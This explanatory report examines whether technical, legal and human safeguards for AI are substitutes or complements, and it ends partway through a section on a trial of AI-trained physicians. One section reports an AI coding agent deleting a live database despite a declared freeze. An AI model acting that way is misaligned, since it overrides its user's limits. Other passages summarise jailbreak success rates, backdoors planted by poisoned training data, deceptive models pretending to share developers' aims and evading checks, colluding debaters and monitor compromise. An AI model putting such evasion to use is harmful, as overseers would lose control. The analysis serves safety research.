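# Technical, legal and human safeguards for AI: substitutes or complements?

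## What are the three kinds of safeguard, and what would make them substitutes?

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to write scams and make fake intimate images. Chatbots give wrong advice in a confident tone, and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, sometimes do things their users never wanted. There are three broad ways to limit the damage: build protections into the systems, pass laws, or help people get better at noticing when a machine is wrong or when someone is using one to deceive them. Governments and companies now pay for all three. Money and political attention are scarce, so it matters whether a country that has more of one needs less of the others, and whether its people and politicians come to think so.

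### Who pays and who acts

A *technical safeguard* is a protection built into or around an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists seventeen in a table. Safety training changes the model itself. Human raters score its answers, and the developer trains it towards those that scored well, so it learns, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. A content filter sits outside the model and blocks harmful text going in or out. A watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels or a text's word choices that lets detection software recognise that a machine produced it.

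Technical safeguards take up the developer's engineering time and computing power, and they can make a model less useful. A model that knows less about breaking into computers, for example, may also be a worse programming assistant. These safeguards depend mostly on the developer, so a user who has never thought about safety gets the same filter as everyone else. Watermarks are a partial exception, because they help only if somebody checks for them.

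A *legal safeguard* is a rule backed by the state. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. An amending regulation of July 2026, summarised in the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems and adds bans aimed at non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. California's law SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety plans and incident reporting. Both laws are ex ante regulation, rules that apply before any harm occurs. The other main form is ex post liability, the duty to pay for harm afterwards. Taxpayers fund the regulators and courts, while firms bear the cost of complying and presumably pass some of it on to customers. Firms must act to comply with a ban or a reporting duty. Liability has little effect until an injured person brings a claim, although the prospect of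 one may make a firm more careful beforehand.

A *human-capacity safeguard* is people's ability to notice, question and correct AI errors or deception, together with the training and working conditions that sustain it. Most public spending on this safeguard goes to *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills needed to use AI and judge its output. In September 2026, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) announced free courses for students, educators, workers and communities. According to *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026), the initiative aims to reach up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 school educators. Divided among them, $13 million is about $12 per person. In Britain, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced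 that four training projects in Barnsley would share just over £800,000.

Taxpayers fund those schemes. In the EU, employers pay as well, because Article 4 of the AI Act obliges firms that supply or use AI to support the AI literacy of their staff. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), by the learning platform AI Campus, firms no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level, a change that took effect in July 2026. Whoever pays, the user has to put time and attention into checking the AI's answer when it already looks finished.

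Human checking can be very valuable. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. The tool alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. The accuracy figure covers only the cases in which radiologists overrode the tool, so it doesn't measure how many of the tool's errors they missed.

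The three kinds overlap. Article 4 is a law, but its purpose is to build human capacity. When the European Commission proposed to loosen it, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asked lawmakers to keep the literacy duty along with other protections. *AI literacy is not a luxury*, an analyst's piece for the European Policy Centre, called for binding mandates to build literacy. Both proposed using regulation to increase human judgement, which counts against treating legal and human safeguards as rivals.

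### The layered picture

Specialists in AI safety usually picture safeguards as layers. In an update of November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrated the idea with slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. Each slice has holes, and a harmful event gets through only where the holes line up. The slices follow the life of an AI system:

1. training methods that limit bad behaviour early in development;
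2. filters and other guardrails in the finished product;
3. monitoring after release, including watermarks and other means of tracing content;
4. societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, recover from or adapt to harm.

The update mentioned the last layer, resilience, only for completeness and left discussion of it to the full report of February 2026. In that report, Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth, the general name for this approach, as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures. They compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together to hold back an infection that none of them stops alone. Resilience comes last because some incidents will get past the other layers. They list different kinds of measures under it: media literacy reduces the force of a shock before it arrives, a human in the loop (a person who supervises the system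 and can override it) keeps things running when an AI system fails, and legal liability helps a society adapt afterwards.

The layers do not match the three kinds of safeguard one for one. Much of human capacity and part of the law are in the fourth layer, while Bengio and colleagues discuss laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 under developers' risk management. The human in the loop appears twice, as a technical control and as part of resilience. The last layer covers more than ordinary people's responsibility, since it also contains insurance, outside audits and the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

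The case for a last layer is that the earlier ones are weak. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, using inputs written for that purpose, though success rates were falling across models released in 2024 and 2025. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and some methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can be reversed by further training on fewer than 100 examples. Fairly simple editing can defeat watermarks. Models whose parameters anyone can download are even harder to protect, because the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a correction.

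Much less is known about the fourth layer. Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested, and find little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI harms. They also warn that human overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and are often too slow to supervise systems that answer millions of users at once. The diagram is thus a sound argument for not relying on any single slice, but it doesn't measure how much the last slice catches, and a government can't use it to decide where to spend the next million.

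### One word, three questions

Economists call two things *substitutes* when more of one lowers the value of, or the demand for, more of the other, and *complements* when it raises that value or demand. An umbrella and a good raincoat are substitutes because someone already wearing the coat gains less from the umbrella, though perhaps still something. A smoke alarm and a fire drill are complements because the few minutes of warning the alarm gives a family are worth more if everyone has practised the way out.

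When Bengio and colleagues write that resilience "complements" technical safeguards, they mean that it adds protection. The economic sense is stricter, since two safeguards are complements only if each makes the other more valuable. A second safeguard can add protection and still be a substitute for the first, because it can't catch what the first has already stopped.

The definition also refers to value or demand, and for safeguards the two can diverge. A safeguard's value depends on how much harm it would prevent. Demand for it depends on how careful people choose to be and on what they ask their governments to require. Whether safeguards are substitutes is therefore three separate questions, one about harm prevented, one about individual care and one about political demand.

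One question is how the safeguards combine to prevent harm. If a bank trains its staff to spot cloned voices, does software that detects them prevent more additional fraud than it would have without the training, or less? The answer depends on which frauds each measure catches. It doesn't depend on whether the bank's customers know about either measure.

Another question is whether one safeguard leads people or firms to behave less carefully because they feel safer. This effect is usually called *risk compensation*. It depends on belief, so a safeguard that does nothing can still cause it if people trust it. A firm might, for instance, test a product less thoroughly because it expects a human reviewer to catch the mistakes.

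The remaining question is whether one safeguard weakens political demand for other rules. *Crowding-out* is a fall in support for one policy because another is on offer or already in place. It can happen among voters who never take a literacy course, if the announcement of the course persuades them that somebody has dealt with the problem. It can also happen inside a ministry, without any change in public opinion.

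Two safeguards can be complements in one sense and substitutes in another. Suppose that the main image generators watermark their pictures, and that a government pays schools to teach pupils how to check for the mark. In preventing harm, the course and the watermark are complements, because a mark is useless to people who do not know it exists. In behaviour, they may be substitutes. Pupils who have learned to look for the mark may assume that any picture without one is a photograph and stop asking where it came from, which helps forgers who remove the mark. In politics, they could be either. A minister might cite the course as a reason to drop a bill that would make watermarks compulsory for every generator, or pupils might notice how many fakes carry no mark and start asking for the bill. An advocate who says that education "complements" watermarking and an opponent who says that it "replaces"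 regulation may therefore both be right about the same course, though all of this is supposition and evidence could overturn any part of it.

### What the main camps hold

Much of the public argument conflates these questions. Several writers for the World Economic Forum treat human judgement as the neglected part of the system. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, argues that regulation works on markets and risk management works on organisations, but neither can determine whether a clinician should rely on a particular risk score for the patient in the room. In Wang's account, most AI failures happen "between the rules", where nobody was in a position to exercise judgement. Wang says explicitly that judgement does not replace regulation but makes it work in daily life, which is a claim that the two are complements in preventing harm. Wang also says that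 the recommended habits need organisational design and no new regulation. A legislator could quote that line as a reason to wait, whatever Wang intended. The evidence is nearly a hundred conversations with people who deploy AI at scale, who may well prefer a remedy they control.

The World Economic Forum article on the radiologists makes a similar complaint, that firms spend heavily on better models and too little on the people who oversee them, but gives law a larger role. It argues that firms budget for oversight and train staff only when weak oversight is a legal risk, as it is becoming in countries such as Vietnam and South Korea, and not when it mostly threatens their reputation, as in Australia and New Zealand. Law and human capacity would then be complements, because legal risk would lead firms to fund and train the people who oversee AI. The article calls the contrast between these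 countries a natural experiment, but gives no spending figures for either group.

Critics say the emphasis on users shifts the burden onto them. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility* (2026), the psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla responds to a case report about a woman whose delusions involved a chatbot. The report had suggested better AI literacy as one form of prevention. Jutla objects that developers design and market chatbots to seem like intelligent beings, because users who trust the product keep paying for it, and that "education alone cannot overcome this intentional persuasiveness". The woman already had long experience with such systems and a firm understanding of how they work. One case cannot show that literacy fails in general, but hers counts against proposing it as the remedy. Jutla compares the focus on literacy with gambling, where the industry steered research and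 policy towards the behaviour of problem gamblers and away from its own practices. Jutla's political charge is that individual remedies displace systemic ones, which could be true even if every literacy course worked. Jutla acknowledges that the case report also called for regulation and safer products.

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, make a related criticism of what the courses teach. They examined four literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, and found that all four train learners to be careful consumers of AI output and include nothing substantive about taking part in how societies govern AI. They attribute this to the interests of the institutions behind such curricula, which they say are typically the ones that build AI systems. That explanation fits their sample badly, since none of these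 bodies is an AI company. They agree that checking outputs and spotting errors are valuable skills, but want courses to teach civic participation as well. If such courses worked, literacy might increase the demand for rules, which is the opposite of the political effect Jutla fears.

The remaining camp holds that every layer is necessary because each is imperfect, which is the position behind the Swiss cheese diagram. Some writers on education have made this position more precise. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that competent users cannot repair a system that gives them no role, and that a procedure for appealing against an AI decision has little value if people have never learned to use it. Competent users and a system that gives them a role are complements in the strict sense, because each is worth little without the other. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) applies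 the same reasoning to AI agents and adds that users learn something from default settings whether or not the designer intended it. If an agent asks for one blanket permission at the start, even a well-trained user has only one decision to make, and must make it before the agent has done anything to judge.

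## When does one safeguard make another worth less, and when worth more?

A bank trains its staff to spot cloned voices and also buys software that detects them. If the software cuts off suspicious calls automatically, the only fakes that reach staff are those it missed, so a better detector leaves fewer frauds for the training to prevent. If the software only shows a warning on the clerk's screen, it prevents nothing until the clerk acts, so a better detector makes a well-trained clerk more useful. The same training and software can therefore be substitutes or complements, depending on how the bank connects them. Simple arithmetic shows how much this connection matters, assuming for now that nobody becomes more or less careful when a safeguard changes.

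### Backups and chains

Suppose 1,000 harmful events, such as fraudulent messages, would occur in a year without safeguards. A filter misses 20% of them, and a human reviewer misses 50% of what gets past the filter. Harm occurs only if both miss, so each backs up the other. The filter lets 200 events through, the reviewer misses half of those, and 100 do harm. If training halves the reviewer's miss rate to 25%, only 50 do harm, so the training prevents 50 harmful events a year.

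Now suppose that the filter misses only 2%. Just 20 events reach the reviewer, of which 10 do harm before the training and 5 after it. The training still halves the reviewer's miss rate, but it prevents 5 harmful events instead of 50. In general, if *N* is the number of events and *t* and *h* are the miss rates of the technical and human safeguards, *N* × *t* × *h* events get past both. Cutting *h* by one percentage point therefore prevents 1% of *N* × *t* events. That number shrinks as the filter improves, so the two safeguards are substitutes.

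Training that prevents fewer events can still be worth paying for if each event is harmful enough. At $20,000 per event, the training is worth $1 million a year beside the poor filter and $100,000 beside the good one, so a $400,000 programme would pay for itself only beside the poor filter. But if each event could kill someone, preventing five might justify almost any programme. If fraudsters send ten times as many messages once the filter has improved, the training prevents 50 frauds again. If the number of messages stays the same, supporters can truthfully call the training as effective as ever, because it halves the remaining harm with either filter, but a finance ministry that counts frauds prevented would find it a tenth as valuable beside the good one.

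In a chain of safeguards, by contrast, every link has to work. Suppose a detector flags 60% of 1,000 errors and people act on 30% of the flags, which stops 180 errors. Training that raises the share they act on to 60% would stop another 180. If the detector flagged 90% of the errors, the same training would raise the number stopped from 270 to 540, a gain of 270. Better detection makes the training 50% more valuable, so the two are complements.

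Suppose two safeguards catch shares *a* and *b* of *N* events. A pair of backups stops *N*(*a* + *b* − *ab*) events, and a chain stops *Nab*. The product *ab* has a minus sign in the first formula because it is the share of events that both backups would have caught. In the second formula it has a plus sign and accounts for all of the chain's protection.

The structure also affects which safeguard to improve first. In the chain where 90% of errors are flagged and 30% of those flags are acted on, raising the action rate by ten points stops 90 more errors, while raising the detection rate by ten points stops only 30, so the weaker link deserves attention first. When a filter that misses 20% is backed by a reviewer who misses 50%, improving the stronger safeguard helps more. Cutting the filter's miss rate by ten points prevents 50 more events, because the reviewer catches only half of what the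 filter misses, while cutting the reviewer's miss rate by ten points prevents 20. The last few points are usually the most expensive, so cost can overturn this ranking.

### Which AI safeguards are which

The table sorts some common pairs by structure.

| Safeguards | Structure | When one improves, the other is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training and a content filter | Backup | Less |
| A content filter and a reviewer who reads everything that passes it | Backup | Less |
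| Approval before an AI agent deletes data, and copies that can restore the data | Backup | Less |
| A monitor that flags an agent's actions and a person who can stop them | Chain | More |
| A watermark and a reader who checks for it | Chain | More |
| A duty to report incidents and a regulator with staff to investigate them | Chain | More |
| A right to appeal against an AI decision and people who know how to use it | Chain | More |

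The same reviewer can be a backup to the monitor or a link in a chain, depending on which outputs they see. A reviewer who reads every output can catch problems the monitor misses, but if they see only what it flags, no amount of training will help them catch the rest. In the study of medical scans described earlier, radiologists caught blood clots that the AI tool had missed, which they could not have done if they had opened only the scans it flagged.

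Many real systems combine safeguards that depend on each other with safeguards that back each other up. Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that security at a nuclear site must detect, delay and defeat attackers. The best guards are useless if nobody notices the intruders or if the intruders finish before the guards arrive. The site therefore needs all three functions, but each may have its own backups, such as a camera and a patrol that watch the same fence.

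A legal ban that deters some offenders works like another backup, because it leaves fewer events for the filter and the reviewer to catch. A legal duty to install a filter protects people only through the filter, so it doesn't add a separate layer. Law also changes how much care other people take, which the arithmetic here doesn't include.

### Safeguards that miss the same things

Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching what the filter missed as at catching anything else. That is often false. A scam polished enough to fool the filter will probably fool a person more often than a crude one would. If *r* is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses, the chance that both miss an event is

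*th* + *r*√(*t*(1 − *t*)*h*(1 − *h*)).

The share of events that two safeguards both miss is *th* + *r*√(*t*(1 − *t*)*h*(1 − *h*)), where *t* and *h* are their miss rates and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is zero, the share is *th*. With miss rates of 20% and 50%, that is 0.10, so 100 of every 1,000 events get past both safeguards. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.06, which raises the number to 160.

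The reviewer in this example still misses half of all 1,000 events, so a test on a random sample would not show a problem. But the reviewer misses 160 of the 200 events that pass the filter, or 80%, and would have missed only 340 of the 800 that the filter stops, or 42.5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer would miss all 200 and add no protection, while still scoring 50% on the test.

Training can lower reviewers' overall miss rate without preventing any more harm. Suppose a course teaches reviewers to recognise crude scams, and they now miss 90 of the 800 events that the filter stops, down from 340. Their overall miss rate falls from 50% to 25%, yet the same 160 events get past both the filter and the reviewers. A narrower course on the scams that beat the filter might cut the overall miss rate only to 42% but prevent 80 harmful events. Anyone who buys training as a backup to a technical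 safeguard should therefore find out what that safeguard misses and test people on those cases.

Safeguards' failures are correlated because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, builds on a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each case has its own difficulty. If the same cases are difficult for the builder and the checker, more flaws escape than multiplying their average error rates would predict. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by dividing the observed escape rate by the rate expected if the errors were independent. For the filter and the reviewer above, this ratio is 1.6. The ratio can fall below one if safeguards are chosen so that each is strong where the other is weak. At a correlation of −0.3, only 40 events would get through.

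### Programs and models that fail together

The best-known test of independence is much older than language models. By 1986, engineers had begun to use "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the output. A form of this method controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. The method's reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

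Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random trials before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases and checked the results against a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

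Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, a well-tested set of safeguards could fail rarely, but its failures could still be highly correlated.

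Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and mostly from programmers with little professional experience. It showed that voting among versions helps less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

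Ghanem describes a 2026 study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of the same interceptor program. The versions again failed together far more often than independent programs would, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another 2026 study Ghanem describes, Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

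Buying the checker from another company may not help much, since different companies train their models on much of the same public material. Better models may not solve the problem either. Goel and colleagues found, according to Ghanem, that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Conventional tools, such as a program that checks for memory errors or a mathematical proof, don't share a language model's tendencies, but they cover only some kinds of fault. A tool that detects crashes, for example, will miss a program that quietly leaks personal data. And if the written requirements permit something harmful, every checker that works from them will pass it, so somebody who knows what the system is for has to review the requirements.

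### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

The benefit of combining the techniques that developers use to keep models safe depends on whether those techniques fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the ten are no better than one, and a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred would fail a tenth as often as all ten combined.

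Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. These include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims during training, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it. They find that three relatively cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses. The first is training on human ratings, the kind of safety training described earlier. The second replaces the human raters with a model that applies written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three might fail under five of the seven conditions, largely because they rely on the same basic way of building a model. Combining them is therefore like using the pair of highly correlated backups.

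Two other techniques look like a better combination. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion isn't a problem for this technique, but an already deceptive model might evade it. Dung and Mai conclude that the pair would cover almost every condition on their list, if the two can be made to work together at all. Both would remain vulnerable if safety training taught a model to behave well only in situations like those it was trained on.

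Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of the techniques already in use. In the example of the filter and the reviewer, a reviewer who misses 60% of events, independently of the filter's misses, lets 120 through. A reviewer who misses only 50%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the filter's, lets 160 through. However, the techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses in their analysis would also make AI systems less capable or much more expensive to train, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will accept this.

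These verdicts are all Dung and Mai's judgements. They measured no failures, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. They also left out monitoring and governance, which they think are promising to combine with alignment techniques because the two kinds of safeguard work so differently. The same reasoning would favour adding human judgement, if people make different mistakes from machines.

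### Do people and models make different mistakes?

Human reviewers and AI models make some of the same mistakes, which makes each less useful as a check on the other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Majority answers from groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Still, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between two models from different companies, so people were a better backup to a model than another model was.

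The possible gain is large. Somebody who always knew whether to trust the humans or the model would have been right on 78.0% of the items, but no method that Shi and colleagues tried came near this. They tested 260 arrangements for choosing between the two answers, most of them based on how confident the person and the model were. On average, even the best selection rule for each arrangement did slightly worse than relying only on the better source. The model's stated confidence was only a moderate guide to whether it was right.

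People who had help from the AI made mistakes more like its own. When Claude Sonnet had the wrong answer, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups who saw a list of possible answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. Results were similar with Google's Gemini, using a method that split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them in advance. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the items the model got right. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed that people were a weaker backup when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues warn that they compared conditions without establishing cause, and they chose tasks on which models do poorly, so the figures do not describe everyday use. Still, the pattern supports Ghanem's advice that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the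 machine's.

In some settings, a hospital or bank can stop an action whenever either the person or the AI model objects, rather than choosing between their answers. This catches everything that either would have caught, but it also produces the false alarms of both. If 1,000 fraudulent messages are hidden among a million honest ones, a reviewer who wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages blocks about 10,000 of them, ten times the number of frauds. The backup model includes only harmful events, so it understates the drawbacks of extra layers.

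### Insurance, and who makes the effort

This section has so far assumed that one organisation owns both safeguards and compares what they prevent. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker asked how someone facing a possible loss would divide money between insurance and two kinds of precaution. Self-insurance reduces the size of the loss, and self-protection reduces its probability. Courbage (2001) summarises their answer in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. Insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, but insurance and self-protection can, surprisingly, be complements.

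Insurance and self-insurance, meaning measures that limit the damage, are substitutes because both leave the owner better off after a loss has happened. Cheaper insurance therefore reduces the demand for self-insurance. Money spent on self-protection, meaning measures that make a loss less likely, is gone if the loss happens anyway. That makes the worst outcome even worse, so a cautious owner may hold back, mainly where the loss is fairly likely. Insurance removes that outcome, and if the insurer also charges less to customers who take precautions, it can lead them to take more. For example, a firm with a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million might pay an annual premium of $100,000. A measure that cuts the chance to 5% would then save it $50,000 a year for certain. This depends on the insurer being able to see the precaution and reward it.

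Ghanem recounts a 2025 case that shows both kinds of precaution. An AI agent on a coding platform deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze, a form of self-protection, failed, but a stored copy, a form of self-insurance, restored the data. Once a firm has reliable copies, having a person approve each deletion in advance is worth less to it. Copies don't help with irreversible harms, such as the release of private images, so prevention keeps its full value in those cases.

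Buyers may not weigh these returns as carefully as the theory requires. In *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, an experimental study, participants shifted between insurance and self-insurance when the unit price rose, but they kept their total coverage roughly constant instead of finding the best combination. If people treat AI safeguards the same way, a new one could displace an old one even where the two would have worked well together.

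Developers, employers and users usually each choose their own effort, and each would like the others to do more. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes three ways separate efforts can combine, using a city wall as the example. Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on the wall, so one person's work is a perfect substitute for another's. Under weakest link, safety depends on the lowest stretch. This is an extreme form of complementarity, because building up a higher stretch adds nothing until somebody raises the lowest one. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

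In Varian's model, each person gains *v* if the system works, bears a cost *c* per unit of effort, and chooses the effort that maximises their expected gain minus the cost. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. For example, a developer might gain 4 from a safe product at a cost of 1 per unit of effort, while a user gains 20 at a cost of 2, because checking is harder from the outside. If the chance of failure is e^(−*x*), where *x* is total effort, each would stop working when that chance falls to *c*/*v*, which is 25% for the developer and 10% for the user. The user therefore does all the work, and the product fails 10% of the time. If they maximised their joint gain, the developer would do all the work instead, because the developer's effort costs less, and the chance of failure would be 1/24, or about 4%. Varian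 notes that in such cases the "wrong" person exerts the effort, and also exerts too little of it. People who think AI literacy shifts a developer's job onto users have this situation in mind.

The order of moves can make this worse. If the user could credibly commit to checking nothing before the developer chose how much to do, the developer would have to do the work and would stop at a failure rate of 25%. The user would still come out ahead, having spent nothing. Developers usually move first, though, by releasing a product. In Varian's model, this gives the safer outcome when the developer has less to gain relative to cost, but it leaves all the work to the user.

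In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, so everyone matches that person. With the same numbers, the developer would stop at a 25% chance of failure and the user would go no further. Full cooperation would reduce that chance only to 12.5%, because every improvement now requires effort from both. In the best-shot case, as with total effort, one person does the work and the others free-ride.

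The number of people involved also matters. When some people find effort harder than others, a larger group makes a total-effort system safer, because it is more likely to include someone who finds effort easy, but it makes a weakest-link system less safe, because it is more likely to include someone who finds effort hard. A workplace is a weakest-link system if an intruder needs only one employee to approve a fake request. A literacy course that reaches 95% of a large workforce may then do little good, and a technical control that works for everyone may be a better use of money. If instead one alert reader can report a fake and have it removed for everybody, the same course could be very valuable, and a few well-trained people may be enough.

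### When an extra layer makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra safeguard can do harm, not just fail to help. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. He named three mechanisms. The new layer may bring a fault that disables the whole system. The people in the system may do less because they expect others to act. Those in charge may take greater risks because they feel safe, which is a form of risk compensation.

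Sagan used aircraft engines to illustrate the danger of a shared fault, an example Ghaffarzadegan retells in *How a System Backfires*. A spare engine helps if another stops, but any engine can also catch fire and bring down the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping harmlessly and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire, and the plane can fly on one. With two engines, the chance of a crash is about 12 in 100,000, and with three it falls to about 3.1 in 100,000. A fourth raises it to 4.0, because three engines already make total loss of power very rare and the fourth mostly adds a chance of fire.

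For nuclear sites, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Similarly, an AI model that monitors an agent may need access to the agent's files and accounts, which gives an attacker one more system to take over. If the monitor and the agent learned from the same corrupted data, a single attack may disable both.

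Sagan's other main concern was shirking. He supposed that one guard stops 75% of attacks and that each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards together then stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, five stop 56% and six stop none. In the formal model in Cheng (2005), *Redundancy and Reliability*, people also free-ride on each other, so a system with more backups can be less reliable. Two reviewers who each assume the other has read the document carefully may well do worse than one who knows that nobody else will read it.

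Bunn accepts that such effects exist but shows how much the conclusion depends on Sagan's numbers. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by 15 percentage points, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there well beyond ten guards. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outnumbered may run away. A larger force can also insist that nobody handles a critical task alone, and a single traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five.

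Simulation has not settled the question. In Ghaffarzadegan's model, shared faults make security fall as a site adds guards, and shirking makes the fall worse, while overconfidence alone has no such effect. But the model assumes that the site's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, and this assumption accounts for much of the result. Bunn recommended collecting data instead. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons and could use them to record how guard forces of different sizes perform. A company that relies on people to check AI output could do something similar at little cost by planting known errors in the work given to single reviewers and to pairs, then counting how many they miss.

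## How much protection does training people's judgement buy?

Real courses seldom come close to halving a reviewer's miss rate, the convenient figure used in the last section's arithmetic. In a trial with almost 20,000 hospital employees, training against fraudulent emails cut mistakes by about a tenth. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did markedly worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Some teaching works, but the successful examples look rather different from the courses most employers buy.

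### Why people accept wrong answers

Researchers first described automation bias among pilots, and later among doctors using decision-support software. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result. The article adopts an explanation by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to put effort into looking for other information.

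If that explanation is right, it limits what a course can do. An hour of teaching can correct someone's belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, but it can't reduce the workload of someone who already knows the chatbot makes mistakes and has forty more messages to get through.

Long practice helps people resist wrong AI advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Beside each scan they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The very experienced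 readers were more than twice as accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those scans. These percentages don't carry over to an ordinary clinic, because a tool that errs on 30% of scans after a perfect start is an unusually hard test.

### Trained doctors and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of AI training, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from the model GPT-4o and the usual medical references. Half of them, chosen at random, saw advice without errors. For the other half,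 the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The flawed and sound cases came in random order, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

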